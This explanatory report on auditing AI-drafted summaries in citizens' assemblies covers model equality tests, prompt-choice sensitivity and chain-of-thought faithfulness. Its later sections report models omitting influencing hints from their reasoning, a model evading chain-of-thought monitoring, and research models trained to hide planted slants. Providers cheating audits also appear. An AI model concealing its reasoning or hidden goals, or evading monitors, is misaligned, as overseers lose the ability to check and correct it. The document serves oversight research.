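Some models last longer, and Claude Haiku 3 was available for 25 months. But a consultation rarely starts on the day a model comes out, so reviewers get only part of that time. An assembly that used Claude Opus 4.1 in March 2026 left reviewers five months to re-run anything. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice of a retirement. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an OpenAI email announcing a round of shutdowns over the following three to six months. That is enough time for a business to move to a new model, but a public inquiry may take longer than that to appoint its chair.

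Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers studying it lose access. It retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and hopes to make old ones available again at some point. That could allow a review one day, but outside reviewers can't plan for one without a date. Amazon and Google, which also host Claude models, set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available a little longer there.

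OpenAI offers both gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which is a snapshot, and gpt-5-mini, an alias that points to a snapshot OpenAI chooses. A developer started the *Clarification needed* thread to ask which snapshot the alias would point to after the dated version closed. Anthropic has dropped dates from its newer model names, but claude-opus-5 is a fixed identifier. Readers therefore can't tell from a name alone whether it refers to one set of weights, so the operator should record whether it does.

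### Instructions the operator never sees

An operator can publish only the instructions it knows about. The provider, or a reseller between the provider and the operator, could add text ahead of the system prompt, and the model's replies may not reveal it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a crude version of this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt saying they were LLaMA, a Meta model, and then asked them who they were. The models usually said they were LLaMA, though occasionally one replied that Mistral, not Meta, had trained it.

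If the service running the model adds a hidden instruction to avoid controversy, that instruction could slant a summary of a heated debate, and nothing in the published prompt would explain the result. Re-running the setup wouldn't expose the instruction, because the service would add it to the reviewer's requests too. The drafts would match, and the slant would look like a property of the model.

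An operator running an open-weight model on its own machine avoids this problem because it assembles the whole input. With a closed model, the operator has to rely on the provider to disclose what it adds to requests. The operator could ask for this in writing and publish the answer with the prompt.

Providers also handle some requests in ways that customers can detect if they check. Claude Opus 5 has classifiers that refuse some requests on cybersecurity grounds, and a customer can choose to have another model answer those automatically. This is unlikely to affect a consultation on bus routes, but if the operator has switched it on, the log should record which model wrote each draft. The model's reasoning text is also empty by default, so an operator who wants even a summary of it in the log has to request one.

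### Testing which model answered

An outsider can check whether a hosting company is running the open-weight model it claims to run by comparing the company's output with that of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, in which the tester collects texts from both sources and judges whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution.

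Their measure compares two texts position by position and counts the places where the tokens match. Call that count *k*. If *x* and *x′* come from the trusted copy and *y* and *y′* from the service, the distance between the two is

average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose two texts from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 places on average, as do two from the service, but a text from one matches a text from the other in only 9. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both ran the same model, it would be about 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the texts into two random piles and count how often the distance is at least 6.

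A test using ten texts for each of 25 prompts had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of tampering, including watermarking and quantisation, which means storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, 16 bits per number. It nearly always detected when the service ran an entirely different model, but the rate fell to about 75% when both models were from the Llama family.

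Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Only two of the companies had disclosed any change that would affect the output. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the services from Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

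In later work, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's original output from that of its quantised copies. The classifiers did no better than chance, though the same kind had separated different models with about 98% accuracy. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers ran the matching test on smaller models with quantised weights, it detected the quantisation less than 20% of the time, often close to the 5% expected by chance. This conflicts with the result from Gao and colleagues, who found that the test worked well on everything except 16-bit weights. A reviewer should measure how often the test catches a known change in the model at hand before treating a pass as evidence that the model is unchanged.

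A dishonest provider can also cheat the test. It could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheap substitute for one request in five. Reviewers can make the first trick harder by writing test prompts that look like ordinary consultation work, such as invented opinions on a local question. Sending the same prompt ten times could also reveal the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester typically draws 100 answers from a trusted copy and checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If both run the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

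Closed models have no trusted copy to download, so auditors have to compare resellers' versions with the maker's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, because models tend to know the same common facts and to answer very obscure questions inconsistently. It flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms as inconsistent with the official version, mostly ones claiming to offer expensive closed models. A town council that buys access through a cheap reseller might publish the wrong model name without knowing it.

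An audit can also report a model switch that never happened. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a substituted model 78% of the time and a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged a change in reasoning effort on the same model 61% of the time. The estimated size of the change was much smaller for reasoning effort than for substitution (0.14 against 0.53), so a careful auditor could tell them apart on average, but a reviewer who doesn't know the operator's effort level could easily mistake one for the other. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes tests that rely only on output as limited in robustness, because modern models behave so similarly.

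All of these tests check the service only on the day they are run, so a pass in October doesn't show which model wrote a statement in March. To show that, someone has to run the test in the same week as the deliberation and keep the results. Keeping a record also helps with closed models because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the reference can be the same service at an earlier date. A reviewer who collects 250 texts during the session can check for drift later, as long as the service still offers the model.

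### A review one year later

If a citizens' assembly publishes its full setup and a newspaper wants to check it a year later, the newspaper's options depend mostly on the kind of model the assembly used.

| | Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, but the service may have altered its version | Only if the provider still offers the model |
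| Same settings | Yes | Usually | Effort level; often no temperature |
| Exact reproduction | Yes, with software that fixes the order of arithmetic, on the same type of chip | Only if the service used such software | No provider promises it |
| Statistical reproduction | Yes | Yes, if the service was running the unaltered model | Only before shutdown |

Exact reproduction is worth the effort because it can confirm or refute the published output for a single table. Statistical reproduction, as the earlier arithmetic showed, needs hundreds of re-runs and gives little evidence about any one statement. If a service returns different text for the same seed, its operator can quietly repeat a request until it likes the result, then blame any later mismatch on rounding.

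Even at the 98% token match that Karvonen and colleagues measured, a 170-token statement has only about a 3% chance (0.98^170) of being reproduced word for word, if mismatches are independent of one another. A reviewer does better to check one token at a time, giving the model the published text so far and seeing which token the seed would pick next, so that one mismatch doesn't affect the later comparisons. If the published token and the model's choice had almost equal scores, rounding is a good explanation for the mismatch. If the published token scored far lower, someone probably edited the text.

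An assembly that expects its result to be contested should therefore use an open-weight model in a deterministic mode and archive the weights, the software and the name of the chip. If it prefers a closed model, it can arrange for an outside reviewer to re-run the setup a few hundred times in the week after the session and store every draft. A journalist who later suspects that the model favored turnout campaigns can count how often they appear in those drafts. But once the model is retired, she can't find out what it would have written under a different system prompt, because nobody outside the company can run it.

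## How much the choice of prompt changes the result

Experiments can measure how much a framing depends on which reasonable prompt is chosen. Several research groups have kept the texts the same and varied the instructions, and the effects they found depend heavily on what they measured.

### One set of comments, five wordings

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a public consultation. It used 1,260 comments that people had sent to the US Department of Agriculture about a rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Four models each classified every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and labelled its main argument in a word or two.

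The researchers worded the request in five ways. One prompt was a bare instruction, and another arranged the task under headings and bullet points. A third swapped in near-synonyms, such as "categorize" for "classify". The fourth told the model it was a senior federal policy analyst, and the fifth gave reasons and examples for each item. The table shows how many different themes each model found.

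| Model | Bare | Analyst role | Headings | Synonyms | Reasons and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 237 | 211 | 204 | 233 | 274 |
| GPT-5.4 | 288 | 248 | 253 | 200 | 196 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 | 190 | 178 | 165 | 122 |
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 139 | 145 | 141 | 122 |

The wording hardly affected the support-or-oppose answers, which matched the researchers' labels on a sample of 150 comments between 92% and 97% of the time. The themes varied much more. When one model ran under two different wordings, on average only 13% of all the labels used across the two runs appeared in both. If each run had 200 labels, about 46 would be shared. Between two different models the figure was 3%, or about 12 labels, so the choice of model affected the themes more than the choice of wording.

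These figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording. The comparison counts only exact matches, so "food access" and "access to food" count as two themes. Each model also ran each wording only once, at default settings, so part of the gap between 288 and 196 may be chance. The models labelled comments, while an AI mediator has to write a summary with room for perhaps five themes out of 200. Small changes in how a model groups comments could change which five look big enough to include, but the experiment didn't test that.

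Najera and colleagues also tried a prompt with a fixed list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up from a sample of the same comments. The number of themes fell to 15 or 16 for every model. This was by far the largest effect of any prompt in the study, and the easiest for an outsider to spot, because anyone can read the list and see whether their argument is on it. The models were still unreliable with the list, with themes that matched the human labels between 41% (Mistral) and 70% (Gemini) of the time.

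### Searching for a convenient answer

An operator could try many prompts and keep the one with the most convenient result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how far such a search can go in social science, where researchers use models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. A typical question is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how someone configured the model. The term comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant.

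One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and five to seven plausible prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. Where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

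Those percentages describe what someone determined to cheat could find by searching 90 or more combinations, and a search that long would find a misleading result even with a good instrument. More worryingly, researchers who picked only one reasonable combination would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour but, with some models, above 65% for classifying ideology or framing, which is closer to what an AI mediator does.

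The experiment changed models and prompts together, so the headline numbers don't isolate the effect of the prompt. Significance tests also have a sharp cut-off, so a few changed labels can change whether a result is significant. Summaries of consultations have cut-offs too, such as the point at which "many respondents" becomes "most respondents".

### Telling the model who is listening

System prompts often describe the audience. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of putting that description in the system prompt and in the user's message. The researchers told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness, and asked for 200 words on each group. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers took the gap between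 the most and least negative scores across audiences.

For five of the six models, the average gap was wider when the system prompt identified the audience than when the reader did so in a message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude described centrists as people who "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, but as drawing on both left and right when the reader said so in a message.

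The two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the effect may come from that instruction. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, an operator who writes "you are summarising for residents of a rural ward" should expect the phrase to affect more than the summary's vocabulary, and should publish where in the input it appeared.

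Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, describes a similar effect on policy advice. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Germany and Switzerland, tested prompts like those officials might write, including details that official guidance encourages them to add, such as which minister will read the briefing. In one test, the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer, but replacing a prominent centre-left politician's name with a centre-right politician's reversed the chatbot's answer about which position the "evidence most strongly supports".

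Marsh reports that similar swaps sometimes changed nothing, and that the chatbot sometimes detected the attempt to steer it. The tests were small and didn't measure how often the reversal happens, but they show that it can happen despite an instruction meant to prevent it.

### Could a reader have predicted the shift?

Some of these shifts are easy to predict. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026), which contains guidelines that grew out of the AlgorithmWatch research, gives an invented example about traffic. Asked for the best way to reduce congestion, a chatbot recommends charging drivers because it is efficient. Asked for a way that limits costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. Anyone can see how the second prompt steers the answer. The effect of "best" in the first prompt is harder to see, because a reader may not notice that the model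 could take it to mean either "most efficient" or "fairest".

The effect of a prompt is hardest to predict when its wording looks neutral. In the food-stamp study, the prompt with reasons and examples gave Gemini its highest number of themes and each of the other three models its lowest, so a reader who expected Gemini to behave like GPT-5.4 would have been wrong. Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict which configurations would produce wrong conclusions, but their statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation. Prompt length and the use of examples accounted for about a thousandth of that 15%. These are crude features, and the exact wording may matter more, but a member of the public reading one prompt has little else on which to base a prediction.

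None of these studies tested whether people can predict how a prompt will affect the result. A simple experiment could show fifty people pairs of prompts, ask which prompt's drafts will mention costs more often, and compare their guesses with a few hundred actual drafts. If people did little better than chance, inviting the public to comment on a draft prompt would achieve little unless the operator also published sample summaries it had produced with that prompt from invented comments.

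*Policy-as-Prompt (2025)*, a paper on moderating online content with language models, describes the same difficulty in explaining decisions that turn out badly. It is hard to tell whether the cause was the wording of the policy in the prompt, the model's interpretation of that wording, or both.

### Comparing the published prompt with its rivals

A sceptic can make a fairly strong case against publishing the prompt. The operator described earlier, who tries thirty neutral-sounding prompts and seals the most convenient one, can publish that prompt in full without revealing how it was chosen. Publication may even help such an operator, because critics will read the prompt, find nothing wrong with it and say so.

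The reply is that a published prompt gives critics something to experiment on. They can replace it with other prompts, keep everything else the same and see whether the framing changes. Helming and Marsh recommend a small version of this to officials, which they call a swap test. Reviewers of a consultation would need a larger one. Suppose a town council publishes a summary of 600 comments on a congestion charge, and the opening paragraph doesn't mention the cost to low-income commuters. A test could go like this:

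1. The reviewers write down what they are looking for before they generate anything, in this case whether the opening paragraph mentions costs to low-income commuters. They also read a random sample of the comments to see how many people raised the point.
2. They collect 19 alternative prompts. People on both sides of the issue and some with no stake in it each write a few, working from the council's task description and without seeing any results. A small panel removes any that tell the model which side to take.
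3. They run all 20 prompts on the same comments, in the same order, with the same model snapshot and settings, and with the instructions in the same position. Each prompt produces 50 drafts, because a single draft could be a fluke.
4. They shuffle the 1,000 drafts and give them to people who don't know which prompt wrote which draft. At a minute each, the reading takes about 17 hours.
5. They calculate the share of drafts with the framing for each prompt and look at where the published one ranks.

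People should do the reading in step 4, because using a language model would bring back the problem that the test is meant to detect. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, using only 100 human labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, against 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for errors. The readers should also work alone, because a human annotator in the food-stamp study changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' labels.

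Suppose 10% of drafts from the published prompt mention the cost to poorer commuters, compared with 24% to 62% of drafts from each of 19 alternatives. If the council had picked one of these 20 prompts at random, it would have had a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of picking the lowest. With only four alternatives the chance would be 1 in 5, however large the gap, so a critic who finds a difference after trying two or three other prompts hasn't shown much. The calculation also assumes that the published prompt and the alternatives come from the same sort of pool. Nineteen prompts written by opponents of the charge would make almost any official prompt look extreme, so both sides have to contribute prompts and the reviewers should publish theirs too.

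The prompt's last-place ranking doesn't prove that the council meant to hide anything. The council may reply that its prompt gave the most faithful summaries. Reviewers can check this by asking respondents how well each summary represents their own view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* collected 4,500 such judgments from people in the United States and trained a small model to imitate them, which would make the check cheaper. It also found that summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority positions. If several rival prompts score as well as the council's and still mention poorer commuters far more often, faithfulness can't explain the omission.

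If reasonable prompts put the point in the opening paragraph anywhere from 24% to 62% of the time, even an honest council's choice of prompt would have had a large, accidental influence on what the town read. If all 20 prompts gave nearly the same rate, the choice made little difference to this framing. The model might still be slanted, since a bias from training would affect all 20 prompts. To check for that, the reviewers would have to repeat the test with a second model.

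Where a deliberation has many tables, reviewers can also look for shifts they didn't think of in advance. *Whose Story Gets Told? (2026)* compares the themes that a model finds in the same life stories with and without a demographic condition. Adapted to tables, the measure scores a theme +1 at each table where it appears only under the alternative prompt, −1 where it appears only under the published one and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all tables. A score near −1 means the theme appears at almost every table under the published prompt and at almost none under the alternative. Because this checks many themes at once, some will stand out by chance, so reviewers should check whether those shifts also appear at tables they have set aside.

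Reviewers need the participants' comments as well as the prompt to run these tests. If a council publishes its prompt but withholds the comments, reviewers can test the prompt only on invented comments, which may not produce the same framing.

### Registering prompts and keeping the rejected ones

Scientists deal with selective reporting through pre-registration, which means filing their plan publicly before they have results. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers using language models pre-register the model, prompts and settings, and report every combination they tested. *Prompt-Hacking (2025)* adds that researchers should document the sequence of prompts and any later departure from the registered ones. For an AI mediator, the commitment described earlier could establish the date of the plan.

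An operator has to try a few prompts before it can register a good one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology (2025)* suggests registering in stages. A council could first register how it will develop the prompt, including which old or invented comments it will test prompts on and who will judge the results. It would then register the final prompt before real submissions open.

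*Policy-as-Prompt* points out that it is unclear which edits to a prompt deserve a formal record. Since even a change of synonyms coincided with a large drop in GPT-5.4's theme count, the safest rule is to keep every version that anyone ran, which software can do automatically. The rejected versions show the pool of prompts the operator chose from. A reviewer can put them through the five steps above, and the operator can't object that hostile outsiders wrote them. But the operator supplies the list, so someone who tried thirty prompts can publish only four unremarkable ones, just as someone who made re-draws can leave them out of the log.

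*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM (2026)* proposes that researchers register their prompts and a rule for choosing the model, then run the study on a model released afterwards. They can't tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet, and the paper reports that a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired label often fails to do so on another. The rule can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it must specify what researchers will do if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

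This would suit public deliberation for a reason the paper doesn't address. If a consultation starts with a newly released closed model, reviewers can re-run it for nearly all of the short time it is available. But the council would be using a model it had never tried on its own task. The approach also protects less against prompts that steer the result through their ordinary meaning than against prompts that do so through a model's quirks. A prompt that asks for "practical considerations" first will probably push most models towards costs, whichever one comes out next.

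An operator can also register several prompts and publish all the results. Baumann and colleagues found that requiring a result to hold across several configurations makes hacking harder, and Najera and colleagues argue for keeping each model's reading separate. The council could run one prompt from supporters of the charge, one from opponents and one of its own, and print the three summaries side by side. That works for a report to councillors, who can read three pages. A citizens' assembly that has to endorse a single statement still needs someone to combine the summaries, and whoever does that regains much of the power over framing that the extra prompts were meant to spread.

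## Why this framing and not another: stated reasons, tracing and model internals

Suppose every check so far succeeds for the statement on compulsory voting that proposed spending on turnout. The fingerprints match, a re-run with the same seed gives the same words, and nineteen rival prompts produce the turnout proposal about as often as the published one does. The reviewer then knows what the operator ran and that the choice of prompt made little difference. But if a participant asks where the proposal came from, the reviewer still can't answer. One of the opinions or the wording of the question may have led to it indirectly, or the model may add something like it to any summary about elections.

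The model's written reasoning might show why it used this framing. If it doesn't, the reviewer can remove opinions one at a time and regenerate the output, or look for a habit the model learned in training.

### What the model writes before it answers

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final text. To test whether those steps mention what influenced the answer, researchers add a known influence and check whether the steps mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to their prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations didn't mention it.

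*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning showed that its answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably do so more often.

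| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young ran each question only once without a hint, through a hosting service, so a few of the switches may be ordinary variation between runs. The lowest rates are for hints that resemble social pressure, which an AI mediator is quite likely to meet. For example, a system prompt might mention that the mayor supports the scheme, and the Habermas Machine reads the group's earlier statement in the revision round. The percentages may not carry over to framings, though, because Young's questions had correct answers and framings don't.

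These rates also depend on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. Young adapted a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

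Which part of the output a reviewer reads matters even more. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A closed model may return no reasoning text unless the operator asks for it, and then only a summary. The published record may therefore contain only the final answer, where such mentions are less common.

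Harmless-looking influences may be the hardest to find in a model's stated reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If an instruction to "be constructive" led a mediator to add turnout campaigns, its reasoning may well not mention the instruction.

Reviewers may be able to learn less from the written reasoning of the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document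 as saying that a later model is even better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests.

Most of OpenAI's evidence on Astra comes from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, an instruction nobody gives a model that is summarising public opinions. An OpenAI study reported by Inc. Russia is more relevant to consultations. It found that recent models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing detailed steps, partly because of how developers build and train them and partly because long reasoning costs money. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs a calculation through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

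OpenAI has also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that reasons briefly, though it uses more computing power. A council that needs 64 drafts can probably afford that.

Reasoning text is still worth publishing because reviewers can test the influences it mentions, even though an influence it leaves out may also have affected the draft. If the reasoning for one draft mentions the instruction to be constructive, the reviewer can delete that instruction, generate a few hundred drafts and see whether the turnout proposal appears less often.

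### Removing a contribution and generating again

The same experiment can be applied to participants' opinions. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the contributions it came from. Software would split the statement into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens, and a model that compares pairs of texts would score each clause against each contribution. The system would then remove the likely sources, regenerate the clause and measure the change, which Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. A reader could click on a clause and learn, for example, that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09. Participants could also see which clauses their own contributions had influenced.

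The knockout is necessary because similar wording proves little. Someone who wrote "more people ought to vote" will score as a likely source of the turnout clause, although the model might have written the clause without her. For a set of contributions *G* and a clause *c*, one can define the influence as

influence(*G*) = P(*c* | all contributions) − P(*c* | all contributions except *G*)

Both probabilities have to be estimated from repeated drafts. If the turnout clause appears in 40 of 100 drafts generated with everyone's opinions and in 25 of 100 generated without one person's, that person's influence is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. Zaghouani doesn't specify how many drafts to generate or give a formula for the influence score.

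Removing participants one at a time also goes wrong when they agree. If three of them make the same point, removing any one may change nothing, and the test would show no influence from any of them. With five participants, a reviewer can avoid this by testing all 32 combinations, including the full group and the empty one, which takes 3,200 drafts at 100 per combination. If a third of the drafts written without any opinions still propose spending on turnout, the question, the system prompt and the model's training are enough to produce the idea.

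Zaghouani illustrates the proposal with an invented deliberation on urban transport. The system sorts the contributions of 200 participants into five themes, one of which comes from 12 people who want better disability access. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design". On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the closest match between the statement and this group's contributions is 0.52, below the proposed flagging threshold of 0.7. One of the 12 objects that this phrase omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the core of their argument. The system writes three alternatives, and a knockout test confirms a causal influence with a score of 0.72. The participant chooses a version, and the log records the change.

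The objection in this example is about accuracy, which a knockout score doesn't measure. A clause can exist because of a group and still leave out that group's main demand.

Tracing backwards from the finished text also misses whatever the text left out. For this Zaghouani defines an erasure score, which adds up, over all the important critiques *x*,

weight(*x*) × (1 − closest match between *x* and any clause)

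A critique with a weight of 0.85 and a closest match of 0.52 would add about 0.41. Somebody has to decide which critiques are important. In the proposal, a minority view gets more weight if few people hold it, if it differs from the other themes and if participants have flagged it.

The proposed deliberation log would store the following for each contribution:

- an anonymised participant identifier and the person's role
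- the time and the round
- the original text
- optional labels for stance and type of claim
- links to evidence
- tags for emotion
- markers for suspected spam or coordinated flooding

The log would also keep snapshots of the theme map, the candidate statements with their provenance, the notes of human reviewers and the final statement. The list doesn't include the system prompt, the model snapshot or the sampling settings, so an outside reviewer who received only this log could read the operator's knockout results but couldn't repeat them. The stance and emotion labels also need care, because any person or model that assigns them is interpreting what people said.

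One of Zaghouani's automatic checks would require every clause to have at least one source with a confidence above 0.5. The turnout proposal would probably fail this check, and the group would find out before endorsing it. They might keep it anyway. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could put forward concrete plans that nobody had proposed, as material for further discussion. A note marking the clause as the model's addition would let people endorse it knowingly.

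Zaghouani estimates that for 500 participants, computing would cost $8 and the knockout tests would take 15 minutes. For 50,000 participants, the estimates are $800 and 18 hours. Zaghouani has specified the system but not tested it. Zaghouani also acknowledges that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly.

### Why one draft beat the others

Knockout regeneration can explain why the model wrote a draft, but the group saw that draft because it also won the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues report that when they tested the Habermas Machine with parts missing, the election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

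The choice of the winning draft is much easier to investigate than the writing. If the log contains each member's predicted ranking of the sixteen drafts, a reviewer can remove one member's ranking and repeat the count, which involves no chance and takes a fraction of a second. If a different draft wins, that member's predicted ranking was decisive.

But it was only a prediction, and the participant may never have seen it. The 2026 paper proposes letting people see and correct these predictions. It also proposes that when the system is unsure about someone, it ask a clarifying question or count a range of plausible rankings for that person instead of one best guess. Participants rank the few statements they do see, so a reviewer could also compare those rankings with the predictions to find whose views the model had misjudged.

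The embedding analysis described earlier is meant to measure how much majority and minority opinions influenced the text itself. Its results are averages over many groups, so they can't show that a particular table got a fair statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest applying the method to the whole set of candidates, which would show whether the sixteen drafts covered the range of opinion before the voting rule chose among them.

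They call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new framings that do more than combine the original opinions. A statement that includes the turnout proposal could therefore score as perfectly proportionate even though no participant had raised the idea.

Their plan to merge statements in stages, from tables to clusters of tables and then to the whole assembly, would help reviewers find where an idea entered. Suppose a final statement drawn from 1,000 residents recommends turnout campaigns. If a cluster's statement mentions them but none of its ten table statements do, the idea entered when the system merged those ten. The reviewer can then run knockout tests on ten short texts instead of 1,000 opinions.

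### Habits left by training

If the idea survives every knockout and every rival prompt, the model is the remaining possible source. To study how well auditors can find such dispositions, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to reveal these behaviours when asked. The behaviours included scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific legislation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. During the audits, the system prompt gave only a fictitious name and maker for the model, so publishing it would have revealed nothing about the behaviour.

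A language model acting as investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers gave the investigator different tools and repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the investigator could do besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have a helper model write many raw texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
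| Have the audited model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of many of the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjust the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The choice of tool can make a large difference, as the results for scepticism about AI regulation show. On the version that was easiest to audit, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that breaks the model's internal calculations into recognisable topics, because it could see topics such as AI governance and ask about them. Writing the start of many of the model's replies worked in 15 runs. But on the models trained hardest to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate fell to about 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

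Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another experiment that year, teams who could only send text and read replies failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that outside auditors of unreleased models generally have only that kind of access. The models in their study used something they had learned, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the start of the model's reply for it was among the most effective ways to expose the secret.

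These methods may need more access than a normal customer account provides. Cywiński and colleagues count having a model complete a half-written user message as non-standard access, so an outside reviewer of a closed model may be limited to ordinary chat. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use every method in the table. An assembly that expects controversy therefore has a further reason to choose open weights.

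It is unclear whether a slant in a real mediator would be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow, planted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than those that arise gradually from a large body of training text. But a provider has little reason to train a model to deny that it likes turnout campaigns. Someone reviewing a deliberation also starts with a specific suspicion, whereas the investigator in the study had to guess among every possible behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that finding the right hypothesis was much harder than checking it.

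A reviewer who suspects a slant can test for it with mirrored inputs. She writes five invented opinions on a congestion charge, three in favour and two against, then a second set with the numbers reversed and arguments of equal strength and length. A mediator without a slant should treat the majority the same way in both. If the majority's main reason opens 80% of drafts when most people support the charge but 55% when most oppose it, something in the system favours the charge. If the gap persists under several prompts, the most likely source is the model's training, though the test can't identify what in the training caused it.

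### What a reviewer can claim about one statement

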